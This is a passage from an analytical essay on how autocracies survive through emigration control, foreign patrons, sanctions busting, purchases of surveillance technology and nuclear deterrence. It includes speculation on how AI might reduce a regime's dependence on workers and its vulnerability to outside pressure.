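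A world government would leave no other community to choose, which is one of the legal scholar Ilya Somin's objections to it.

Hirschman thought forest peoples in Brazil and central Africa might have come closest to this ideal. Among the Nambikuara of Brazil, families whose chief demanded too much or failed to find food joined another band, so no chief could become much of a tyrant. But these societies were no match for centralized states that made leaving difficult.

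Money can usually move more easily than people. Montesquieu welcomed the bill of exchange, a written order to pay, because it let merchants hold wealth that a king could neither find nor seize. He thought rulers would have to govern more wisely once sudden confiscation stopped working. Adam Smith pointed out that a landowner can't take his land abroad, but an owner of capital who dislikes a tax can move to another country and take his capital and the jobs it supports with him.

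Hirschman accepts that capital flight restrains governments but doubts that it mainly restrains tyrants. By the 1970s capital often fled from governments that planned to tax the rich or share the gains from growth more equally, so the threat of flight protected privilege. That threat is also weakest against the most powerful states, whose capitalists feel they have nowhere else to go. Emigration also affects countries unequally. A large country can easily absorb a small one's emigrants, while the small one may lose workers it can't replace, so exit should constrain a great power less than it constrains a country like Ireland.

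### East Germany before the Wall and in 1989

East Germany at first let people leave, partly to get rid of former fascists. Over the dozen years after its founding in 1949, 2.7 million people left, about 15% of the population, according to *How Authoritarian Governments Decide Who Emigrates* (Michel, Miller and Peters, 2023). Many of them were young and well educated, and the country's planners warned that industry would suffer. In August 1961 the government built the Berlin Wall. From 1962 to 1988 it authorised about 25,000 departures a year, compared with an average of about 225,000 a year before the wall.

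Ireland was losing people even faster. Between 1956 and 1961 about 15 of every thousand inhabitants left each year, mostly for Britain. Emigration became an election issue, and in 1958 the Irish parties accepted a national plan to develop the economy. The plan attracted foreign capital. Fewer people left in the 1960s, though Hirschman isn't sure whether this was because of the plan or because Britain had fewer jobs to offer. Emigration pushed the Irish government into reform, while the East German government had the means and the will to stop people leaving.

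Even with the Wall, East Germany remained unusually vulnerable to emigration, because West Germany granted citizenship to any East German who arrived. For decades emigration mostly weakened the opposition by removing its members. But in 1989 flight and protest together brought the regime down, which led Hirschman (1993) to return to his theory. On 11 September that year, Hungary opened its border with Austria to East Germans. Thousands of others climbed into the grounds of the West German embassy in Prague.

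Emigration had been a rather secret matter, but now crowds were leaving in front of television cameras, and everyone could see that the regime was losing control of its border. The departures also upset people who wanted to stay. In Leipzig some demonstrators shouted "We want out" and others shouted "We're staying here", meaning that the country should change. About 70,000 people marched there on 9 October, and the police did not shoot.

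The regime tried to use emigration against its opponents until the last night. On 9 November large crowds came to the Wall, believing the government had already opened it. One checkpoint commander received orders to pick out the more aggressive people, stamp their papers to prevent their return, and let them through. Within hours the guards let everyone through.

Places that had lost more emigrants earlier in the 1980s had smaller protests in 1989, according to research that Michel and colleagues cite, including Pfaff's *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany* (2006). This is compatible with Hirschman's account. Slow, steady emigration removes organisers and breaks up their groups, while a sudden exodus shows everybody at once that the regime is in trouble. In an earlier article, Pfaff and Hyojoung Kim found that protest in East German counties rose with emigration up to a point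 and then fell.

### What happens to those who stay

Swedes could leave Sweden freely, and one large study covered 1.1 million emigrants, according to Benevit (2024). In *Exit, Voice, and Political Change*, Karadja and Prawitz (2019) examined whether the places emigrants left became more politically active. Poverty could have caused both emigration and unrest, so they used the weather to isolate the effect of emigration. Severe frosts in the 1860s started the first wave of emigration to the United States, especially from places where travel to a port was cheap. The first emigrants helped others to follow, so the effect lasted for decades.

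The method amounts to comparing two pairs of municipalities, one pair near a port and the other far from any port. In each pair, only one municipality had unusual frost. Frost may have changed local politics by making people poorer, but it should have done so in both pairs. If the frost-hit municipality later differed more from its partner in the pair near the port, the extra emigration is the likely reason.

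Karadja and Prawitz found that emigration from Sweden substantially increased labour movement membership, strike participation and voting, and also increased local welfare spending. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests that workers who stayed but had contacts in America could bargain harder with their employers and risk organising, because they could get a job abroad if organising went badly.

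The economist Per Pettersson-Lidbom disputes these results. According to Stockholm University's *Per Pettersson Lidbom publishes in Journal of Comments and Replications in Economics* (2022), he reports that they don't hold up when he changes the control variables, corrects the calculation of statistical uncertainty, or uses what he considers a better measure of emigration. If he is right, the Swedish data are too weak to settle the question.

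*Restraining the Huddled Masses* (Miller and Peters 2020) studied autocracies around the world, using half a century of data on migration between pairs of countries. Because rulers control emigration, the actual numbers are a poor guide to its effects. Miller and Peters therefore used geographic and socioeconomic characteristics to estimate how many people each country could be expected to send, and where. Autocracies whose emigrants were expected to go mostly to democracies were more likely to become democracies, and their rulers allowed less emigration. Where people left mainly for economic reasons, regimes tended to survive and to allow more emigration.

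Peters and Miller (2018), in *Better Democracy Promotion through Immigration*, estimate that greater emigration to democracies makes a country seven times as likely to democratise within five years. This is a very large effect, but the initial chance is small. If a regime had a 2% chance of giving way to democracy in that time, the chance would rise to 14%, and the regime would still probably survive. The effect of emigration is also hard to separate from that of other kinds of contact, because a country close to rich democracies trades with them and hears their news whether or not its people move there.

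Peters and Miller think emigrants learn how elections, unions and a free press work and pass this on to their families. The money emigrants send home has a less clear effect. A family that can use it to pay for a private school makes fewer demands on the state, which can then spend more on its police. But the money can also free families to support an opposition party, as Peters notes in *Overseas voting isn't the only way migration affects democracy*.

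*Emigration and Political Contestation* reports that greater emigration reduced political violence, protests and strikes between 1960 and 2010, though more emigration to democracies could increase peaceful protest. Barry, Clay and colleagues (2014), in *Freedom of foreign movement, economic opportunities abroad, and protest in non-democratic regimes*, also argue that freedom to leave reduces unrest in only some circumstances, since it matters little to people who have no prospects elsewhere.

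Nineteenth-century European governments generally found emigration convenient because many actual or potential revolutionaries left for America. A study of Italy before the First World War, cited by Hirschman, found fewer socialist votes where emigration was higher. Many of these countries were also extending the right to vote at the same time. Hirschman suggests that the two were connected, because giving the vote to those who remained was safer once so many discontented people had left. If so, emigration can make reform easier as well as unnecessary.

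In Cuba, emigration mainly helped the regime. During the Mariel boatlift of 1980, Fidel Castro's government sent away several thousand current and former political prisoners, along with about 10,000 people who had occupied the Peruvian embassy. The regime was still in power forty years later. Venezuela has lost close to eight million people since 2014, about a quarter of its population, but Maduro stayed in office until his capture.

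### How rulers control who leaves

About 82% of autocracies restrict exit without sealing their borders completely, according to Michel and colleagues. Roughly two-thirds use exit visas, no-travel lists, limits on who can get a passport or other controls. Many of them deliberately let opponents leave because this costs less than imprisoning them. Erich Mielke, the head of East Germany's secret police, complained that political prisoners were eating the state's food and asked why they shouldn't leave.

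Letting dissidents leave gives anyone who wants to emigrate a reason to become a dissident. East Germany dealt with this by making the application process painful. Officials often began by offering applicants something, such as a better flat, to withdraw. People who persisted could lose their jobs or go to prison. Among successful applicants, those whom officials had identified as opponents had waited an average of 2.7 years since first applying. The regime most wanted to lose very determined people, and only they would put up with this process.

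Michel and colleagues tested the argument on a random sample of 540 emigration application files from East Berlin in the 1980s. The regime approved 29% of first applications, and 54% of applicants eventually got out. It responded to 59% of first applications with surveillance or imprisonment. It was more likely both to approve people with a record of active opposition and to punish them for applying. Pensioners got out more easily than others, and professionals less easily. Officials justified refusing doctors and nurses by saying that their departure would harm their patients.

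The East German regime could not keep demand for emigration under control for long. West Germany had made two large loans conditional on easier travel and emigration, and in 1984 the regime let out tens of thousands of people it regarded as enemies and criminals. Opposition groups lost so many members that some temporarily stopped working. But the number of applications quadrupled, and according to an internal report, each approved departure tended to produce one or two new applicants.

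Regimes can also control people through their relatives. Peters and Miller write that Eritrea's government is so worried about defections that it often tells athletes travelling abroad that their families will lose their homes if they don't come back.

Governments restrict the movement of money in similar ways. China allows each citizen to buy only $50,000 worth of foreign currency a year. Its foreign reserves fell from almost $4 trillion in mid-2014 to about $3 trillion in January 2017, partly because people and companies were moving money out. Officials began to enforce the limit more strictly, and the outflow slowed. Capital flight was a serious nuisance for a large state with control over its banks, but hardly a threat to the regime.

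### Repression of people who have already left

An exile can still publish, raise money and advise a foreign government. Many regimes therefore pursue their critics abroad, a practice known as transnational repression. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan's *Collaboration and Resistance* (2026) records 126 new incidents in 2025, including assault, kidnapping and assassination. Their database contains 1,375 incidents since 2014, committed by at least 54 governments, more than a quarter of the world's total. The Jakarta Post's *Transnational repression worsened last year* (2026) lists China as the leading perpetrator in 2025, followed by Vietnam and Russia.

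The database covers only direct physical incidents, not online threats, and Freedom House, which maintains it, thinks it probably captures a small fraction of the total. An earlier count found 735 incidents up to the end of 2021. On those figures, the database grew by about 92 incidents a year until then and about 160 a year afterwards. Better recording may explain part of the difference, however, and 2025 was below the recent average.

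Detentions and unlawful deportations made up 97 of the 126 incidents, and a regime can rarely carry these out abroad without the host government's help. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China after holding them for more than ten years, although other countries had offered to take them. A Thai minister said the deportation avoided retaliation from China. Kenya at first denied helping Ugandan agents abduct the opposition politician Kizza Besigye in Nairobi, then admitted it and cited trade between the two countries.

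Interpol, which passes police information between 196 countries, was involved in at least 11 of the year's incidents. It has 45 people to check more than 10,000 arrest requests a year, and it generally presumes that a government's accusations are reasonable. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan write that democracies seldom help foreign security services directly, but that their immigration systems sometimes have the same effect. The United States deported a Russian dissident in 2025, and Russia arrested him on his return.

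Most of these arrangements are informal favours. A new government in Nairobi or Bangkok could stop granting them, unless an AI-enforced treaty of the kind MacAskill describes had made them permanent.

### If machines did the work

AI could greatly reduce what a regime loses when people leave. In a standard economic model, if a fraction d of workers leaves and labour earns a share s of national income, output falls to (1 − d)^s of its former level. Suppose 15% of workers leave, a share similar to East Germany's loss before the Wall. If labour earns 60% of income, output falls by about 9%. If machines do nearly everything and labour earns only 5%, output falls by less than 1%. The government also no longer has to provide for those workers and their families, so it may have more money to spend on its army and police.

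Such a regime might treat its whole population as East Germany treated pensioners, whom it let emigrate because they cost more than they produced. That would be good for people who wanted to leave, if another country took them in, but their departure would put little pressure on the rulers.

People who lived on dividends or state payments would fit Tiebout's model better than today's workers do, since no job would tie them to one place. But they could also find it harder to get another country to admit them, because a government that didn't need workers would have less reason to attract residents, unless they brought wealth. Competition for people would then weaken among the countries that receive emigrants as well as among those that lose them.

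Oil gives a rough idea of how this might work, because it too can pay for a government without much labour. Venezuela's rulers survived the emigration of a quarter of the population but coped much less well with losing specialists. In 2003 President Hugo Chávez dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company after a strike, and many of the engineers went abroad. Oil production later collapsed, though poor investment and American sanctions also contributed.

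AI specialists may have similar leverage for now. In March 2025 The Information reported that some employees of the Chinese company DeepSeek had to hand in their passports. But a few hundred researchers are easier to watch and to pay well than millions of workers. Their leverage would also disappear if AI systems could do their work.

Capital might matter more as the need for labour fell. Smith's distinction between land and movable wealth applies quite well to AI. The owners of a model can copy it to another country within hours, but they can't move a data centre and its power supply that quickly. A regime could seize the data centres, but investors would probably build the next ones elsewhere. The prospect of losing that investment would restrain a government that depended on private or foreign investors. A government that already owned enough chips and factories would have less to fear,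 especially if automation also freed it from foreign trade.

AI would also make selective emigration easier. Research assistants had to read the more than 20,000 pages in the sample of East German files, but a language model could read every application in the archive. A modern police force could combine such files with messages, purchases and travel records to guess who was likely to organise a protest or leave secretly. It could then expel the organisers and keep the engineers without waiting for either to apply. Wrong guesses would matter less to a regime that could lose almost anyone without much harm to itself.

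Some rulers might close the border even if they needed nobody's labour, either for prestige or to keep exiles from helping a foreign enemy, as the Cambodian exile Heng Samrin helped Vietnam. East Germany needed more than 40,000 troops to guard its border, and the guards sometimes fled. Conrad Schumann, a nineteen-year-old policeman, jumped over the barbed wire two days after work on the Berlin Wall began. Cameras and drones could replace most border guards if the regime could trust the software that ran them.

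## Foreign patrons that keep regimes in power

East Germany's rulers relied on Soviet soldiers as well as their own border guards. Soviet tanks crushed the strikes and demonstrations that spread to hundreds of towns in June 1953. Several hundred thousand Soviet soldiers remained in the country, but they stayed in their barracks in autumn 1989, and the regime fell.

In political science, a black knight is a patron that helps a regime withstand pressure from other states. In their research on economic sanctions, the economist Gary Hufbauer and his colleagues used the term for countries that helped the target hold out. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way later applied it to powers that shield autocrats from Western pressure to democratise. Democracies can also be patrons of autocrats. The United States, for example, gave Egypt more than a billion dollars a year in military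 aid for most of Hosni Mubarak's three decades in power.

### What patrons supply

Cuba has depended on foreign fuel for most of its time under Communist rule. The Soviet Union sold it cheap oil and overpaid for its sugar. When that support ended, the economy shrank by about a third, but the regime stayed in power. From 2000 Venezuela supplied cheap oil in return for the work of Cuban doctors and security advisers.

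A patron can also send weapons or troops. Even if the troops never fire at anyone, they can help by guarding bases and power stations while the ruler's own men deal with the crowds.

Diplomatic cover reduces the penalties a regime faces for repression. Russia and China can each veto sanctions in the UN Security Council, and a rich patron can make another country's sanctions ineffective. According to *Ties to the Rest* (Tansey, Koehler and Schmotz, 2017), King Abdullah told President Obama during the 2011 protests against Mubarak that Saudi Arabia would replace any aid the United States withdrew. Mubarak still fell a few days later.

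Friendly observers can endorse a flawed election. *Five Questions on How Dictators' Clubs are Defending Autocracy* (Debre, 2025) cites African Union and Arab League endorsements of elections in countries like Uganda and Egypt. Governments also share methods of repression. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body that includes China, Russia and several Central Asian states, has helped China pursue Uyghurs across borders.

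### Linkage and leverage

Levitsky and Way (2005), in *International Linkage and Democratization*, explain why Western pressure works on some autocracies and not on others. They distinguish leverage, a government's vulnerability to outside pressure, from linkage, the density of a country's ties to the United States, the European Union and Western-led institutions. A small country that needs foreign loans is vulnerable to Western pressure, but a black knight, or rival patron, reduces that vulnerability by offering the loans itself.

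Linkage works mainly through people inside the country. Exporters, students with foreign degrees and politicians who want to join the EU all lose if their country becomes isolated. Foreign journalists and campaigners are also more likely to notice abuses in a country with close Western ties. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of its first round of membership talks, largely because of how Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar was governing. The next year voters gave his opponents a majority. Levitsky and Way argue that leverage achieves little without linkage, because a ruler with few Western ties can hold a somewhat cleaner election, receive his loan and otherwise govern as before.

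However, rulers have some control over these ties. Tolstrup (2014), in *External Influence and Democratization*, calls the politicians who strengthen or cut them "gatekeeper elites". His cases are Ukraine and Belarus, which both lie between Russia and the EU. In Belarus, President Alexander Lukashenko kept the economy tied to Russia and drove out Western foundations. If autocrats avoid Western ties because they intend to stay in power, a lack of such ties is partly a result of entrenchment.

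### Ties among autocracies

Tansey and colleagues applied the idea of linkage to ties between autocracies and gave several reasons why these ties should help a regime survive. Officers and businessmen who profit from foreign trade or aid may lose it under a new government. Autocratic partners are unlikely to punish repression, and they may want to prevent a revolution in a neighboring country for fear that it will spread. Autocracies can also teach one another how to control protests.

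The study followed 250 autocratic regimes from 1949 to 2008, using data from Geddes and colleagues. It estimated how a regime's risk of breaking down changed with its ties to all other autocracies, controlling for factors such as growth, state capacity and ties to democracies. The table shows the effect of increasing each tie by one standard deviation.

| Tie to other autocracies | Size of the increase | Reduction in the risk of breakdown |
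|---|---|---|
| Trade | 18.3% of national income | 86% |
| Diplomatic missions | 4.6 per million inhabitants | 39% |
| Migration | 8.9% of the population | 24% |
| Geographic closeness | 186,652 km less in total distance to all other autocracies | 17% |

Regimes in the trade part of the analysis broke down 206 times in 3,912 regime-years, or about 5% a year. An 86% reduction would lower this to 0.7%. A regime with a constant annual risk of 5% has an even chance of lasting about 13 years, compared with nearly a century at 0.7%.

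Some of this probably reflects reverse causation, because a regime that has lasted longer has had more time to find trading partners. Tansey and colleagues tested for this by using older values of each tie. The effect of trade was still clear with figures from four years earlier but not from five, and the effect of diplomatic ties faded after one year. The effect of migration remained at every interval they tested, and geography can't be a result of a regime's survival, but these two effects are much smaller.

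Ties to China and Russia gave no additional protection. In the trade estimates, regimes that traded more with the two countries were somewhat more likely to break down. A regime's total trade with autocracies already includes this trade, so the result doesn't show that trading with China and Russia made regimes less stable overall. The data end in 2008, before much of China's foreign lending.

The evidence on regional organisations is similar. Debre studied about 120 autocracies and 70 such organisations, from the Arab League to the Southern African Development Community (SADC), and found that a regime's survival depended most on how autocratic the other members were. Belonging to a highly autocratic organisation like the Gulf Cooperation Council made a regime more than six times as likely to survive, whether or not one strong state dominated the region. She estimates that the typical time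 until democratisation was about 70 years in a highly autocratic organisation and about 40 in one with much more democratic members.

These clubs protected regimes against democratisation but not against coups. SADC blocked the publication of independent reports on Zimbabwe's 2008 election and helped broker a deal that kept Robert Mugabe in power. When his own army and party removed him in 2017, SADC did nothing, since the same party would go on ruling. Rulers seem to help each other when they fear the trouble could spread to them, and a palace coup in Zimbabwe did not threaten Angola's government.

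Autocracies choose which organisations to join, so membership may partly reflect a regime's existing determination to resist democracy, which would have kept it in power anyway. Still, *Understanding Authoritarian Regionalism* points out that help for a friendly autocrat looks more legitimate when it comes from a regional body than from a single patron, especially if that body presents itself as a common market.

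### Trade that defeats sanctions

Some of the most effective help comes from countries that trade with the regime for profit and have no wish to protect it. When one country stops trading with another, prices in the sanctioned country shift and competitors leave, so firms from third countries can make unusually large profits there. The political scientist Bryan Early calls the countries where these firms gather "trade-based sanctions busters."

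*Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) summarises Early's study of nearly a hundred cases of American sanctions between 1950 and 2002. A single sanctions buster made the sanctions 30% less likely to succeed in a given year and the United States 7% more likely to give up. Aid had a smaller effect on success. When the target's foreign aid rose by around $230 million, sanctions became 9% less likely to succeed, but the United States became 41% more likely to give up. A regime that uses foreign aid to pay its supporters is vulnerable when the donor withdraws it, and sanctions became 9% more likely to succeed when aid fell by a similar amount.

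The countries that undermined American sanctions were often America's friends. Canada, Japan, Britain, France and Spain all traded with Cuba, and Iran got around sanctions for decades through the United Arab Emirates. Early's *Sleeping With Your Friends' Enemies* examined 77 sanctions cases from 1950 to 1990 and found that the sanctioning country's close allies were more likely than other states to undermine its sanctions. Perhaps they expected Washington to forgive them. So a regime under sanctions can find trading partners even in a world with one dominant alliance, though that alliance can sometimes cut off the trade. The EU and, to some extent, the Emirates later joined the American campaign against Iran.

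### Bahrain, Belarus and Syria

Three recent regimes faced popular revolts with a patron behind them:

| Case | Threat | Patron's main help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, 2011 | Mass protests against the monarchy | About 1,500 Saudi and Emirati troops and police, and money | The same family kept power |
| Belarus, 2020 | Protests and strikes after a rigged election | A Russian loan, and a police reserve that never crossed the border | Lukashenko kept power but became more dependent on Russia |
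| Syria, 2015–2024 | Civil war | Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed ground forces | Bashar al-Assad held on for nine years, then fell in eleven days |

Bahrain was the easiest to protect. It is a small island connected to Saudi Arabia by a causeway, and trade between the two was worth about 42% of Bahrain's national income. The Saudi rulers also feared that a successful revolt by Bahrain's Shia majority would encourage their own Shia minority. According to Tansey and colleagues, the Saudi troops freed Bahraini forces to repress the protests rather than doing so themselves. The Gulf monarchies also set up a $20 billion fund for Bahrain and Oman. Bahrain, which had about 600,000 citizens, used part of the money to create 20,000 jobs in its interior ministry.

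In Belarus, the promise of Russian help may have been enough to keep Lukashenko in power. He claimed 80% of the vote on 9 August 2020, and hundreds of thousands of people marched against him. On 27 August President Vladimir Putin said Russia had a police force ready to enter Belarus if the situation got out of control. Belarusian officers considering whether to change sides now had to expect Russian reinforcements. Putin also promised a $1.5 billion loan in September, and Russians replaced striking staff at state television.

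For years Lukashenko had used Russia and the EU as leverage against each other. After 2020 he could hardly do so, and in February 2022 Russian troops attacked Kyiv from Belarus.

Assad's forces were short of men and losing ground when Russian aircraft began bombing his enemies in September 2015. On the ground he relied on the Lebanese militia Hezbollah and other fighters that Iran paid and organised. By 2018 he had recovered most of the large cities. The war then stalled with rebels still controlling the north-west, and his patrons became busy elsewhere. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in autumn 2024 Israel killed Hezbollah's leader and much of its command.

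On 27 November 2024 rebels led by the Islamist group Hayat Tahrir al-Sham attacked from north-western Syria. They took Aleppo within days and entered Damascus on 8 December. Russia carried out some air strikes, Iran evacuated its personnel, and Assad fled to Moscow.

Assad's patrons had won back territory for him, but they had not given him an army that could hold it. His conscripts earned very little, and many abandoned their posts. Foreign support had probably also made him less willing to compromise. A few months before he fell, Turkey, which backed some of the rebels, offered him talks, and he insisted on conditions that Turkey would not accept. Having two patrons should have been safer than having one, but wars in which he wasn't fighting had exhausted both by late 2024. If Russia and Hezbollah had been as strong as they were in 2016, the rebels might well have stopped at Aleppo.

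### Who buys AI surveillance

When a foreign patron sells a regime cameras and facial recognition, the technology stays after the patron's advisers leave. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) compiled a list of 1,636 international deals from between 2008 and 2021. They searched company announcements and news reports by computer, and people then checked the results.

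China was the largest exporter of surveillance AI with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell it to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, after allowing for China's sales of other advanced technology. American exports did not show this pattern.

The timing of purchases gives a better idea of what the buyers wanted. Beraja and colleagues compared each country with itself in other years. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, its chance of buying Chinese surveillance AI that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, though the lowest estimate is only marginally significant. Purchases were no higher in the years before or after. Mature democracies didn't buy more during unrest, and the autocracies didn't buy more of China's other advanced technology, but they did buy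 more Chinese weapons.

Later events are consistent with entrenchment. One of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that bought the most during unrest became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. But if the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in this direction would still occur by chance about 11% of the time. Beraja and colleagues also found that elections became less fair in countries that bought during unrest, and they attribute both the purchases and the decline to the same push for control. The decline looked similar, though less certain, when the equipment came from the United States.

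Eleven African governments have spent at least $2 billion on Chinese "smart city" surveillance, such as facial-recognition cameras and the control centres that run them. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy* (2026) attributes the figure to a study by the Institute of Development Studies. Nigeria accounts for more than $470 million, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). The journalist Jevans Nyabiage reports that Chinese companies supplied all eleven countries and that Chinese banks increasingly finance the projects.

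Wairagala Wakabi, who co-edited the study, argues in CIVICUS's *AI* that governments use these systems to monitor dissent. The total does not measure how well the cameras work or how many arrests they have led to. The eleven countries include some that hold competitive elections, such as Kenya.

Selling surveillance equipment to a regime does not necessarily mean trying to protect it. Countries that received more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, which suggests that many of these deals are ordinary business. American firms have also sold servers, cloud services and biometric systems to Chinese police agencies, according to an Associated Press investigation that Biometric Update summarised in October 2025. After the Tiananmen massacre in 1989, Washington restricted exports of police equipment such as helmets and restraints, but the rules barely covered computers.

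Unlike a foreign garrison, a camera network can keep working after its supplier loses interest in the regime. But it needs repairs and new software, so the supplier keeps some influence. If future police forces ran on a patron's AI systems, the patron might be able to monitor everything its client does, or disable the police.

### Patrons who replace their clients or leave

Patrons usually want military bases, oil or votes at the United Nations, and a different ruler can often provide these just as well. In December 1979 Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, where the Communist president, Hafizullah Amin, had repeatedly asked for their help. They killed him and installed another Communist, Babrak Karmal. In Yemen in 2011, Saudi Arabia backed a plan under which President Ali Abdullah Saleh resigned but many members of his regime kept their positions.

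Patrons can also make peace with their client's enemies. Putin received Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, in Moscow in October 2025. Russian aircraft had bombed al-Sharaa's forces less than a year earlier, but Russia wanted to keep its bases on the Syrian coast. Venezuela's patrons gave Maduro little help when American forces came to capture him. Russia had sold him weapons and China had lent him tens of billions of dollars, but neither fought for him.

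Losing a foreign patron's money can hurt a regime more than losing its troops. The Soviet army left Afghanistan in February 1989, and Karmal's successor, Mohammad Najibullah, surprised most observers by surviving for three more years on Soviet arms, fuel and cash. Soviet aid ended at the beginning of 1992, and he lost power that April.

How much a patron adds to a regime's life therefore depends on how long the patron stays. Suppose a regime has a 5% yearly risk of falling without a patron and a 1% risk with one. It would last 20 years on average without a patron and 100 with a permanent one. If the patron has a 5% chance each year of leaving for good, the average is only about 33 years. But if the regime can always find another patron, after a gap of two years on average, the average rises to 75 years.

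### Does a multipolar world add protectors or challengers?

A regime is more likely to find a replacement patron when there are several great powers. After the Soviet collapse, Western governments were almost the only large source of aid for Africa, and many one-party states there soon allowed competitive elections. Benin and Zambia voted out long-serving presidents in 1991. Their rulers could no longer threaten to turn to Moscow, though economic crisis and local protests had also weakened these regimes. An African ruler whom the West cuts off today can ask China, Russia or one of the Gulf states for support.

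Protecting a regime also requires less agreement among states than putting pressure on it. Sanctions work badly unless nearly all of the target's important trading partners join, and a single sanctions buster can seriously weaken them. An additional great power is therefore more likely to spoil a campaign against a regime than to make it succeed.

Great powers also create challengers for one another's clients, as the United States did by arming the Afghan mujahideen. A regime with a strong patron and an equally strong foreign enemy may be no safer than one with neither. But most small autocracies matter too little for great powers to compete over them in this way, and their most likely challengers are protesters and Western aid donors. Multipolarity probably adds more protectors than challengers for these regimes.

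Great powers generally have no patron able to rescue them. Russia could lend Belarus $1.5 billion and offer it a police reserve, but nobody could have done anything comparable for the Soviet Union in 1991. A client regime's protection can therefore be permanent only if its patrons are very secure or easy to replace.

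## Whether AI and deterrence could make a regime safe from outsiders

A regime that no patron can rescue has to protect itself. To ignore other countries for good, it would need three kinds of immunity:

- Immunity to invasion means that no foreign government could remove the regime at a price it would be willing to pay.
- Immunity to economic pressure means that embargoes, capital flight and emigration could not weaken the regime enough to endanger it.
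- Immunity to falling behind means that the regime would stay safe even if its rivals became far richer and better armed.

A regime that faces no invasion and needs little foreign trade can still fall if it lags behind other countries. Tokugawa Japan traded very little with the outside world for more than two centuries, and nobody tried to conquer it. But it fell behind, and the shogunate collapsed within fifteen years of the American fleet's arrival in 1853. The Soviet Union's nuclear weapons kept invaders out but could not repair its economy, and it still had tens of thousands of warheads when it broke up.

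### North Korea's weapons

The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 and probably comes closer than any other regime to ignoring its rivals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. North Korea had about 60 of them, 30 more than in 2023 according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026).

The political scientist James Fearon thinks that a small nuclear arsenal matters more than the size of a country's economy or army. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2% of China's. Before nuclear weapons, a country that small would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Today the United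 States has thousands more warheads than North Korea and still can't safely invade it.

Fearon compares a war between conventional armies to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear states is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un would presumably accept a very high risk to stay in power, and no foreign government would accept as much to remove him.

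Nuclear weapons protect a regime better than they protect every village on its border. Ukraine, which has none, seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024 and held some of it for months. (North Korean soldiers helped to drive the Ukrainians out.)

Nuclear weapons don't fully explain North Korea's safety either. It first tested one in 2006, 53 years after the Korean War ended. Until then it relied on artillery within range of Seoul and on a defence treaty with China. But Iran's regime had no nuclear weapons in 2026, and the United States and Israel killed its leader. North Korea had prepared for such an attack in 2022 with a law that orders an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces.

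### What North Korea still needs from abroad

Sanctions can do little harm to a country that trades as little as North Korea. DW's *How China keeps North Korea's economy alive* (2026) puts North Korea's 2024 output at $26.6 billion, about a seventieth of South Korea's. Its recorded trade that year was $2.7 billion, about a tenth of its output, whereas South Korea's trade is worth around 80% of its output.

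In January 2020 North Korea closed its border against COVID-19, a harsher restriction than sanctions. Recorded trade fell by more than three-quarters in two years, but the Bank of Korea estimates that the economy shrank by only about 5%, and the regime stayed in control. However, North Korea has no oil of its own, and crude kept arriving through a pipeline from China. China accounted for 98% of North Korea's official trade in 2024, according to Jones's *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China*. So North Korea can withstand pressure from nearly everyone as long as China doesn't join in.

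North Korea's other income also comes from foreigners. DW cites a South Korean estimate that arms sales to Russia have earned it between $7 billion and $13.8 billion since 2023. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. The stolen amount is about twice the $3.13 billion of trade that Asia Business Daily's *Effect of North Korea-Russia Economic Cooperation* (2026) gives for all of 2025. A regime can hardly live on such theft unless richer countries exist and are connected to it.

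In the early 1970s, incomes in North and South Korea were roughly equal. Income per person in the South is now 28 times as high, and Jones adds that people there live ten years longer. He advises treating such figures with caution, since the North has published no regular national accounts since the 1960s. The North Korean regime has survived falling so far behind partly because it keeps its people from seeing the South, and partly because a warhead built with decades-old technology can still destroy a city.

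But North Korea hasn't let its weapons fall behind in the same way. It keeps adding warheads and testing new missiles, and Russia has paid it for shells and soldiers partly in weapons technology. So it is well protected against invasion and fairly well against economic pressure. It can safely fall behind other countries only while its missiles can survive an attack and get past foreign defences.

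### How AI could help

Sanctioned economies often lack skills and spare parts more than raw materials. AI could redesign an imported pump so that a local workshop could make it, or find a substitute for a chemical that no one will sell. If AI-controlled robots could also build more robots, a country's population would no longer limit its workforce.

Substitutes for imports usually take extra energy to make, though. North Korea makes a textile fibre called vinalon from coal and limestone, which saves it from importing cotton or oil but uses a great deal of electricity. Nazi Germany made most of its aviation fuel from coal until the Allies bombed the plants, and production fell by more than 90% between April and September 1944. Self-sufficiency protected Germany from a blockade but not from bombing, so a regime's immunity to economic pressure may depend on its immunity to military attack.

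An automated army would spare a regime from recruiting and feeding soldiers, but it might also make numbers more important. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes a RAND analysis in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller fleet of better ones. In the underlying model, which dates from the First World War, a force's strength grows with the square of its numbers if every drone can fire at every enemy drone. A side with three times as many drones therefore wins unless each enemy drone is more than nine times as effective. A rival with ten times the factory output of a stagnant regime could send ten times as many drones of the same quality, and would be a hundred times as strong in an open battle.

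Fearon expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, because an invader has to advance and expose its forces to better sensors and more accurate fire, while defenders don't have to fight in the open. He also thinks hacking could discourage attacks, since a general who suspects the enemy has penetrated his systems can't be sure a complicated operation will work. The exception would be a state that could remove hostile code from its own systems and disable its enemy's, at least until the enemy recovered.

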